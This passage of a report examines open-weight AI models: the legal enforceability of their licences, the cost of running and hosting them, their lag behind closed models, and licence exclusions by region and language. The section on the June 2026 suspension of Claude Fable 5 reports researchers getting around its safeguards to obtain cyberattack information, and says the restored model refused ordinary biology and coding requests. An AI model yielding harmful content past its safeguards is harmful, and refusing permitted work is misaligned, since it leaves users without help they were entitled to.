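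It is doubtful that anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, in which a developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights arguably amount to a procedure for turning one string of text into another.

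A developer could answer by comparing weights to compiled programs. An American court gave compiled programs copyright protection in 1983, although nobody can read their ones and zeros, and people who download weights copy the whole file, just as software pirates do. Henderson and Lemley seem right to reply that a compiler only translates text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

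Other arguments for copyright in the weights are no easier to make. A developer might claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns the data, and scraping whatever is available takes little creativity. It would also have to argue that the weights contain the data, the same claim authors and newspapers make in their lawsuits against AI companies. Copyright probably protects the deployment code, but users can run the weights with someone else's code.

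This is all a prediction about how courts would rule. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) still found no settled precedent. It also considered weights unlikely to qualify, but cited Henderson and Lemley for this, so it adds little independent support.

If US law does not protect model weights, a permissive licence gives Americans a permission they don't need. It still has some value as a promise not to sue, and as a permission in countries that turn out to protect weights. A restrictive licence loses much more of its value, because its conditions depend on the developer's right to refuse permission.

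### Contracts and people who never agreed

A contract can exist without any copyright. Someone who clicks "I agree" before downloading Llama from Meta's official page has probably made one, since American courts require little more than reasonable notice of the terms. But a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads the weights and uploads them to another site without the licence, and a company downloads them from there. Meta could sue the student under the contract, but it would need a copyright to sue the company. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

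The chain of repeated restrictions in an OpenRAIL licence breaks in the same way as soon as one person forgets to pass them on.

Even the student might have a defence, because contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when this rule blocks contract claims. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that courts may enforce a simple two-party contract because, unlike copyright, it requires an agreement. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022. The website Genius did not own the song lyrics it published, but its terms forbade copying them, and it sued Google for doing so. The court rejected the claim because Genius was seeking control over copying, a right that only copyright law can grant.

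Two years later, Judge William Alsup in California ruled against X (formerly Twitter), which had tried to stop a company from collecting and selling X users' public posts. Alsup held that X could not use mass terms of service to set up a private copyright system over material it didn't own.

These cases threaten some clauses more than others. Henderson and Lemley think bans on training rival models are the least likely to survive, because they restrict reuse of outputs the developer doesn't own and suppress competition. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance, because it concerns harm to others rather than copying. Promises to pay usually survive, even in the stricter courts.

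That last point favours the revenue thresholds of 2026 over the older prohibitions, because a threshold leads to a negotiated price. Alsup said that his ruling was not about "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A signed agreement between Moonshot and a cloud company would be such a contract, and should bind the cloud company even if nobody owns the weights of Kimi K3. The weak point is that the cloud company may decide it doesn't need to sign.

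### Database rights and trade secrets

The European Union has a separate right that protects investment in a database, even if it has no human author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify because they are a collection of numbers that anyone can retrieve one by one. One obstacle is that European courts count money spent on gathering existing material, not on creating new data, and training creates the weights. Another is that a single weight has no meaning outside the calculation it belongs to. The right is also for makers based in the EU, so Mistral could claim it more easily than Meta or Moonshot. The United States has no equivalent.

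Trade secret law is more useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. In August 2026, Beijing Daily reported that a district regulator had imposed a fine of 100,000 yuan in a case about AI software for translating and dubbing short dramas. An employee had copied the program, cracked its database and used both at a new company. The former employer had never published the software, so it was still a secret. K3's training data is also still a secret, but its weights are not, because Moonshot published them.

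### What courts and regulators had decided by late 2026

Judges have said more about weights in disputes over other people's copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songwriters, and that the parameters therefore counted as copies, even if they stored the words only as probabilities. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* calls this the first European ruling to treat memorisation as a copyright issue. In the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court of England and Wales held that the image generator Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its training images and so cannot be an infringing copy, according to Intellepedia's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*. In December 2026 ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* reported that the appeal focused on the weights.

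Neither court had to decide whether a developer owns the weights of its model. The Munich court's reasoning would give songwriters a claim over part of a model, but it would not by itself give OpenAI one.

Chinese law matters here because Chinese companies wrote many of the restrictive licences of 2026. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, summarised in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. The guidance covers breaches of AI licensing contracts and the division of liability between open source developers and those who build on their work. It allows courts to protect datasets as compilations or trade secrets, but leaves open whether AI-generated material can be copyrighted.

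The Beijing Internet Court held that a person who made a picture with Stable Diffusion was its author because they had chosen the model, the prompts, the settings and the final image. A developer could argue by analogy that choosing the data and settings for a training run makes it the author of the weights. This argument looks more promising in Beijing than in the United States, but the developer would still have to answer the objection that weights are purely functional.

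Chinese regulators have also protected a developer's name. National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) describes a Beijing firm that used DeepSeek's logo to promote a "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool", although it had no connection with the company. The regulator fined it 5,000 yuan for unfair competition. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone distribute R1 but not pose as DeepSeek. The regulator could act without asking who owned the weights. This supports the MiniMax users who recommended using trademark law against careless hosts.

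### What a developer can see

The developer of a closed model can enforce its terms without going to court, by cutting off a customer's access. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the account of a customer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. The developer has records of how customers use the model, but Henderson and Lemley point out that this kind of enforcement requires close monitoring, and that it is unclear how much monitoring takes place.

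Downloaded weights send no usage data back to their developer. The developer can learn of a licence breach from a public code repository, a host's price list or a news report, but it has no such evidence when a company runs the model privately on its own machines. Even public copies can be hard to remove. In 2023 Meta sent copyright notices to take down unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

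Public authorities can act against misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered image models to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. The licences of such models commonly forbade this, but the developers had not sued anyone. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses to prohibit than leave that decision to private licence terms.

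California has combined the two approaches in its AI Transparency Act. Developers must put hidden markers in AI-generated content and require their licensees to keep the marking function working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it shouldn't matter whether copyright protects the weights, but enforcement still depends on the developer finding out that the function was disabled.

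### Missing and discarded licences

Many users never see any licence terms. In 2025 a project in collaboration with the Open Source Initiative collected the metadata of 20,069 models on Hugging Face whose name or metadata included the word "open". About 58% had no known licence, while 28% were under Apache 2.0 or MIT. A keyword search gives an unrepresentative sample, but Jewitt and colleagues cite a broader survey of the site in which 65% of models had no recognisable licence label.

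Most of the models in the keyword search were versions of larger models, so many of the missing licences are probably due to people who modify a model and upload the result without filling in the form. The large developers are not the main cause. Only about 8% of the 2,028 models that the same project checked from seven of them, including Google, Meta and Alibaba, lacked a known licence.

When a model is released without a licence, any copyright owner keeps all rights by default, so a cautious company would avoid the model. The company has less to worry about if weights have no copyright, but its lawyers can't be sure whether they do.

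Two studies followed licences from models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected metadata on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular ones. They analysed the code to exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL, only 0.4% of the links from model to project led to a project with a licence of that kind, and most led to one with a permissive licence.

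The researchers classed 35.5% of all links between models and projects as violations. This figure depends heavily on their rule that an application must carry the model's restrictions. When they applied two existing compatibility tables, the rate fell to 3.2% and 1.1%. They fairly object that those tables were designed for ordinary software. But a program that calls a model by name often contains no weights. It downloads them from Hugging Face, where the original licence is displayed, so a programmer who puts the MIT licence on their own code may not have violated the model's licence. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence that projects often omit a model's restrictions than that a third of these projects are unlawful.

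The 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, 4.2% of those with an AI-specific licence on the model also had one on the application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has an AI-specific licence that restricts harmful uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had a licence outside the AI-specific category. Permissive licensing was kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, which is unsurprising because most programmers choose a permissive licence anyway.

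This study tracked licence labels, not the full legal texts, and could include only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Neither study measured what happens when someone fine-tunes a restricted model and uploads the new version, the point at which OpenRAIL licences are supposed to pass on their restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to add contracts or gate downloads rather than rely on labels.

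People also neglect permissive terms. The same group's *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 3.2% of models with a permissive label included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications. Keeping a notice takes little effort, so people probably neglect restrictive licences more out of carelessness than to escape their terms.

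### Acceptable-use policies since 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the standard account of what developers prohibit. It covers 30 developers, 12 of which had published the weights of their main model. Klyman coded their policies line by line and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation and harassment were each prohibited by 26 of the 30 developers, but weapons by only seven. Anthropic prohibited 69 categories of use, and some small start-ups prohibited fewer than a quarter as many.

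Klyman reports that all ten companies in a 2023 transparency survey published their prohibitions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users a reason when they enforced them. Almost nobody was being paid to enforce the licences of downloadable models. Large customers may also have had different rules, since developers negotiate separate contracts with cloud companies. A regulator who read only the public policy could be wrong about who was using a model and for what.

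The legal analysis and the GitHub studies have since supported Klyman's doubts about enforcement. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found licences with use restrictions on 12.1% of models and open source licences on 61.5%. Developers had also rewritten the standard clauses, so two models with apparently similar licences might prohibit different things. The paper calls for software to track whether users comply, which would be difficult to build for models that run on private machines.

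The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, prohibited anyone from hosting its Falcon 180B model as a service. This rule, which is in Klyman's collection, now looks like an early sign of the 2026 licences. Such a ban is much easier to police than one on disinformation, because a host has to advertise the service.

### Missing labels and signed deals

Henderson and Lemley conclude that most of these terms would be hard to enforce in court, and the evidence on compliance is not very reassuring for developers. Klyman's partial reply is that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it.

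The reply is strongest for large firms. A cloud company that hosts K3 does so in public, is rich enough to be worth suing, and would be relying on an untested legal theory if it ignored the licence. It may also want Moonshot's next model. Platforms such as GitHub often remove files after receiving a copyright notice, before any court has decided whether the copyright exists. Insurers and corporate buyers could also put pressure on firms to comply by asking which licences a product depends on, though there is little public evidence that they do this for AI models.

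This division would explain why most users ignored the requirement to display a "Built with" label, which costs little, while DigitalOcean and Chinasoft agreed to pay Moonshot for K3. An unlabelled product doesn't show which model it uses, and the model's developer would gain little from suing over it. A host has to name the model to sell it, and the revenue is worth the developer's effort to pursue.

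The deals are weaker evidence of enforceability than they seem, because DigitalOcean might have paid for the deployment help and early access in its agreement even under an MIT licence. Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be stronger evidence if they led to contracts that covered only permission to use its models.

A better test would come if a large American host offered K3 openly and refused to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could sue, but if the court ruled that nobody owns the weights, every other American host that had not yet signed would no longer need to. If Moonshot did nothing, the hosts already paying would have less reason to renew.

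## Accessibility and who can run a model

A student who finds Kimi K3 on Hugging Face may download it, modify it and use it for coursework without asking Moonshot or paying anything. But the files take up about 1.5 terabytes, and the software has to hold all of them in the memory of fast, expensive chips. The student's laptop probably has about a hundredth of that much memory. Even when a licence permits use, people need the hardware and skill to run the model, or someone who will rent them both.

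### Running Kimi K3

The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits are used to store each one. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) estimates the memory in bytes by multiplying the two numbers and dividing by eight, the number of bits in a byte. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the actual files at 1.56 terabytes. Most developers train at 16 bits, and users who compress such a model to 4 bits lose some of its ability. K3 avoids this loss because Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits.

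K3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 896 sections called experts. For each token, it uses only 16 of them, plus two shared ones, so about 104 billion parameters are active, less than 4% of the total. K3 therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but the design doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights, because the next token may need a different 16 experts.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the set-up guide for a widely used program that serves models, lists eight of the newest data-centre chips as the minimum, and several machines for real traffic. Dugan, who writes for the cloud company DigitalOcean, found that eight suitable AMD chips rent for about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, even if nobody sends the model a single question. Older chips also work. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s for $64 an hour. A business with many customers would need far more than the minimum.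 Mozilla's configuration for serving K3 lists 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At DigitalOcean's rate, 64 chips would cost about $220,000 a month.

The alternative is to pay a host for each token. When Dugan wrote in July 2026, Moonshot and DigitalOcean both charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the $27,800 monthly rent for eight chips would buy about 1.8 billion output tokens. Dugan's example of a heavy user consumes 50 million tokens a month and pays at most $750, so about 40 such users would have to share the chips before renting made financial sense. This estimate understates the number needed because it prices every token as output. If three quarters were input, each user would pay $300, and covering the rent would take more than 90 users. Neither estimate includes an engineer's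 salary.

Control is worth the extra cost of self-hosting to some organisations, such as a hospital with confidential records or a laboratory that needs its model to stay the same throughout an experiment. Dugan points out that many hosts don't store customers' data, which weakens the privacy argument for self-hosting, though the hospital would have to trust that the host was telling the truth.

### One card or one phone

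Ordinary hardware can run much smaller models. The table applies Dugan's rule to K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | Eight or more data-centre chips |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 gigabytes | One gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 2 gigabytes | A recent phone |

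Each model needs some extra memory for the user's text. Someone who already owns the card or phone pays only for electricity. A single data-centre chip can hold a larger model. One version of Inkling-Small, an Apache-licensed model from the American company Thinking Machines, needs about 180 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia B300, according to Tom's Hardware.

These models are less capable, but the gap is smaller than the difference in size might suggest. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* listed scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Qwen3 4B scored 43, and a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters scored 57. On the version of the firm's index in use in September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best downloadable model for a single server at 52.6 and the best for a single chip at 40, when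 the leading closed model scored about 63. Small models later make up part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models of a year or less before.

A very small model can be enough for a narrow task. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, which no hosted service could offer, however cheap.

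Small models also tend to carry the fewest legal conditions, as Alibaba's and Z.ai's do, so a person who runs a model at home may never encounter a restrictive clause. Most of the people whom K3's licence would allow to run it cannot afford the hardware.

### What hosts charge

Hosts make large models affordable by sharing each machine among many customers, who each pay for a small part of it and only while using it. Dugan estimates that eight chips can handle about 40 requests to K3 at once if each uses the model's full limit of a million tokens, and about 600 if the requests are short.

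Once the weights are public, any company with suitable chips can run the model for customers. Many sell through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models where customers can easily switch suppliers. A host that finds cheaper electricity or writes more efficient software can undercut the others, and the developer can't charge much more than the hosts do. By contrast, only Anthropic and the cloud companies it has chosen can sell Claude Fable, so its price depends on competition from other models rather than from other sellers of the same model.

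K3 didn't fit this account well when it came out. DigitalOcean charged the same as Moonshot, and Thunder Compute, another company that rents out chips, lists the same $3 and $15 for K3 through OpenRouter. Hosts may have had too few suitable chips to compete on price. But DigitalOcean also has a paid agreement with Moonshot, and such payments could keep prices up.

Suppose a host would accept $10.50 for a million output tokens, and Moonshot takes 30% of K3 revenue, the upper figure reported from its talks with the largest cloud companies. The host must charge $15 to keep $10.50, an increase of 43%. Moonshot pays no such share, so it can undercut any host that does. Hosts below the revenue threshold also owe nothing and could sell at $10.50, but the low price could attract enough customers to push them over the threshold. A revenue threshold could therefore leave users paying close to the developer's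 own price, even though anyone can download the weights. How much of the fee users end up paying depends on how easily they can switch to a different model.

They can switch quite easily, which may be why Moonshot charges less for K3's successor. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters and costs $2 and $10, a third less than K3 at launch. The table combines prices from ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published on 23 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The last column gives the cost of a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000.

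| Model | Downloadable | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | $1.40 / $4.40 | $1.84 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | No | $1.50 / $7.50 | $2.25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | $2 / $10 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | No | $2 / $10 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | $4 / $20 | $6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | $8 / $40 | $12.00 |

GLM-5.3 is the cheapest, and its licence exempts every host with less than $10 billion in revenue. The low price is consistent with stronger competition among hosts, but the model may simply cost less to run. K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much as Fable 5.2 but no less than GPT-6.2 Sol, a closed model that ranked nine places higher in a ranking for building web pages reproduced by ITHome. Customers who want cheap tokens therefore no longer have to choose a downloadable model. Price per token is also an imperfect measure of cost,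 because some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same job. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison based on cost per test, in which GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming test at less than a fifth of the cost.

A permissive licence doesn't guarantee a low price from the developer. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro, which it had released under the MIT licence. This was the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded, but customers could look for another host. Google's customers had no such option when the introductory price of Gemini 4 Carbon, a closed model, ended on 30 November and the rate doubled to $4 and $20.

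### How far downloadable models trail closed ones

Most estimates measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable model. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three in October 2025. Mozilla got 4.4 months in September, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the leading Chinese models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

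The newest figure is slightly lower. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better downloadable model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

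The practical gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the test's questions. Epoch also finds a longer lag of six to seven months in cyber ability.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, warns that the general gap could grow to nine months. By then, American officials had tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and closed developers had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. The article also gives scores from another Artificial Analysis index, 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro. This 18-point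 lead may still amount to only three months, since the two indexes use different tests and the leading closed models had improved quickly that autumn.

Downloadable models seem to lag the leading closed models by three to four months on the abilities that public tests measure, and probably by longer in other kinds of work. That estimate applies to people who rent the largest downloadable models from a host. Someone with a single gaming card is further behind, perhaps by a year. For much routine work, the lag won't matter. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, who runs an app-building company and compares using a leading closed model for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street".

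### Why fewer open models reach production

Customers have moved quickly towards downloadable models. Gillin reports that these models' share of the tokens passing through Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Yet the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* found that buyers used them far less than their prices and test scores would predict. On OpenRouter, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. That was before most of the growth Gillin describes, and closed models' higher prices also increase their share of revenue.

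In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, counting any downloadable model as open. The results appear in Mozilla's report and in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. Among these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a product or system that people relied on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

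The gap exists partly because open models are easy to try. Many people download a free model out of curiosity, and some of them were never going to build a product with it. Multiplying the shares gives about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one, a much smaller difference.

Mozilla also asked about obstacles, with 1,411 answers after weighting. The developers named:

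- infrastructure or computing costs (27%)
- security, privacy or compliance (26%)
- maintenance and updates (24%)
- the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%)
- a lack of specialised support (22%)
- performance that wasn't good enough (17%)

Another 12% reported no major challenges. In South Asia, 39% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, compared with 18% in Greater China.

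SlashData argues that a lack of tools, rather than money, limits the use of open models. Among 954 professional developers, the share running closed models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees. For open models, it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData reasons that large companies would have overcome a shortage of money or expertise. The argument is plausible, but cost was still the most common complaint. Large companies may also have stronger reasons to buy closed models, such as an existing contract with a cloud provider or a legal department that wants a supplier to hold responsible.

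Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. The production gap is one of the report's more credible findings because Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

The list of obstacles had no separate entry for licences, so it provides little information about them. When Mozilla announced the report in July, SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero said that 31% of buyers prioritised licensing terms. Lambert thinks licences have not determined which models people adopt so far, though he expects that this could change.

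For its 2026 presidency of the G7, France commissioned *Benefits of AI openness* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The paper looks at costs across whole organisations and economies. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, it finds that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. A summary by UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian research institute, adds that organisations with the size, skills and infrastructure to run a model well on their own or rented chips can save a lot of money at large scale. That agrees with Dugan's arithmetic, but the SlashData survey suggests that size alone doesn't lead organisations to put many more open models into production.

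The OECD also found a statistically significant link across 33 countries between economic growth and open source AI activity, measured by contributions on GitHub. This is weak evidence that openness causes growth, because a growing economy employs more programmers, who then contribute more code. Code contributions also don't show how many people in a country can run a model. The paper excludes the risks of openness, so it can't show whether the benefits outweigh them.

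### What closed services do better

A person with no technical training can start using a leading closed model on a website within a minute. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, on the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $20 a month. Twenty dollars would pay for about half an hour on the eight chips that K3 needs. Google offers programmers a free tier of Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For someone with an old phone and very little money, a free closed service may be the most accessible AI, if it is available where they live.

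Mozilla acknowledges that closed providers include by default what many corporate buyers ask for: independent security audits, terms that meet American health privacy law, and an option for the provider to keep no data. The provider also handles faults, updates and surges in demand, the jobs that developers using open models complained about. Closed models can also be better at particular tasks. In a test with several facts hidden in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

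Hosts can provide much of this convenience for downloadable models too, and the student who can't run K3 can rent it without understanding the hardware. The remaining difference is mostly in support and paperwork, and hosts could reduce it without changing the models.

### When access stops

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a more powerful model with fewer users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check its customers' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

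The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

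The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back slightly later, so buying a closed model from a different seller had not protected them. The restored model had new safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users complained that it refused basic biology and ordinary coding requests. A writer at the computer hardware site ServeTheHome had been making good progress on a project with Fable 5 when it disappeared, and found the older Claude models much less accurate at the same work.

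DeepLearning.AI calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

Nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy of K3 in this way. The file keeps working whatever Moonshot or a government decides, and a researcher can use the same model next year as today. This is as true of Llama as of DeepSeek-R1. When a developer routinely retires an old model, it can disrupt customers as much as a government order, although they get more warning. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. That gives an app company plenty of time to adapt, but it may not be enough for a hospital that has spent two years testing a tool built on the model.

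A downloaded copy still needs chips and someone to maintain the software around it, and nobody will improve it unless its owner does. People who rent a downloadable model have less protection than people who run it themselves. Their host can drop the model or go out of business, and a government can order hosts in its country to stop offering it. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even under a ban, a customer might find a host in another country, which Fable's users could not do in June.

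Customers can also use a closed model for daily work and keep a downloadable one as a reserve. Hosts charge by the token, so the reserve costs almost nothing until the customer needs it, though the customer still has to test that it can do the job.

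## Inclusiveness and who is left out

Both the licence and the training of an AI model can leave people out. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes companies based in the European Union, so an engineer at a French company may have no right to run the model even with all the chips it needs. A Yoruba speaker in Nigeria does have that right, but Yoruba isn't among the languages Meta trained the model to support.

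### Licences that exclude by place

In Llama 4's acceptable-use policy, Meta withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. With Llama 3.2, they could still use the text-only versions. Every Llama 4 model that Meta released accepts images, so the exclusion covers them all.

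Llama 4's EU restriction applies to people who build products on the model, but Europeans may still use those products. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office build a product on the model and may sell it to Europeans. Its European employees may use the model for their jobs but not for their own projects. An American firm could therefore hire engineers in Lyon to build a Llama 4 product for French customers, while a French firm could not. Researchers, universities and government agencies whose use is prohibited can write to Meta, which decides case by case.

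In 2024, before it released the first multimodal Llama, Meta explained why it would exclude the European Union. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes its complaint about "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta suggested that the problem was how long regulators took to interpret data protection law, rather than the law itself, and it didn't exclude the United Kingdom, which has similar law. European regulators had recently objected to Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, so the exclusion may have been partly meant to pressure them.

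In the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one user asked people to stop calling Llama 4 open source because its licence excludes Europeans. This exclusion would disqualify the licence even if Meta dropped its user threshold and its list of forbidden uses, since an open source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups.

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). European regulation was still in place, so Meta evidently found the legal risk acceptable for a model of that size.

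Chinese developers have also excluded some places from their licences. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, from December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for video makers, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could post clips made with the model on YouTube or sell them. The software Arunderan used offered the model by default but did not make clear whether EU residents could use the clips in these ways.

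MiniMax's licence for its H3 video model excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the first three exclusions to changing rules on AI video, likenesses and copyright, and the US exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios over AI-generated video. MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the company denied the studios' claims in a stock exchange filing.

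Anyone may still use H3 through MiniMax's paid service, so a video artist in Seoul can rent the model but has no right to run it. This reverses the usual comparison between downloadable and closed models. The company says it can filter content and protect minors on its own servers but loses that control once others run the weights. Huxiu cites H3 as evidence that licence restrictions don't always have a commercial motive. The lawsuit makes MiniMax's legal reason believable, but the exclusion also steers customers in four rich markets towards the paid service.

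People in the excluded places can apply for a licence if they promise suitable safeguards. The form required a company name, and an independent developer asked what someone without a company should write. MiniMax's Ryan Lee told another user that applicants would get access automatically, which suggests little review. One commenter expected only companies to obey the exclusion, since nothing stops anyone from downloading the weights. The weights are hosted on Hugging Face, an American site, and Shinku, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, asked how that was supposed to work.

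### Languages, skills and company decisions

Meta lists 12 supported languages for text in Llama 4, up from eight in Llama 3.1, out of about 7,000 spoken worldwide. Anyone licensed to use the model may fine-tune it for another language, but this requires digital text or recordings, which are scarce for many languages.

Speakers of these languages may also pay more for a worse result. A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens, keeping common strings of letters whole and breaking unfamiliar ones into smaller pieces. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A host that charges by the token can therefore charge up to 15 times as much for the same message, and the text reaches the limit on how much the model can process at once sooner.

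Companies have little commercial reason to collect training data for a small language. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, Raffi Krikorian writes that te reo Māori, the Māori language, has no commercial market to speak of. The permissive licence on a model such as DeepSeek-R1 removes a legal obstacle for its speakers but provides no money for collecting the data.

Skills are also unevenly spread. In the developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 31% of respondents in South Asia named a lack of specialised support as an obstacle to using open models, compared with 16% in North America. Only 5% in South Asia reported no major challenges, compared with 21% in North America. The regional table has no column for Africa and covers only developers who were already adding AI to applications. With the cost of hardware as a further obstacle, a free download may be of little use to the people advocates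 of openness most want to reach.

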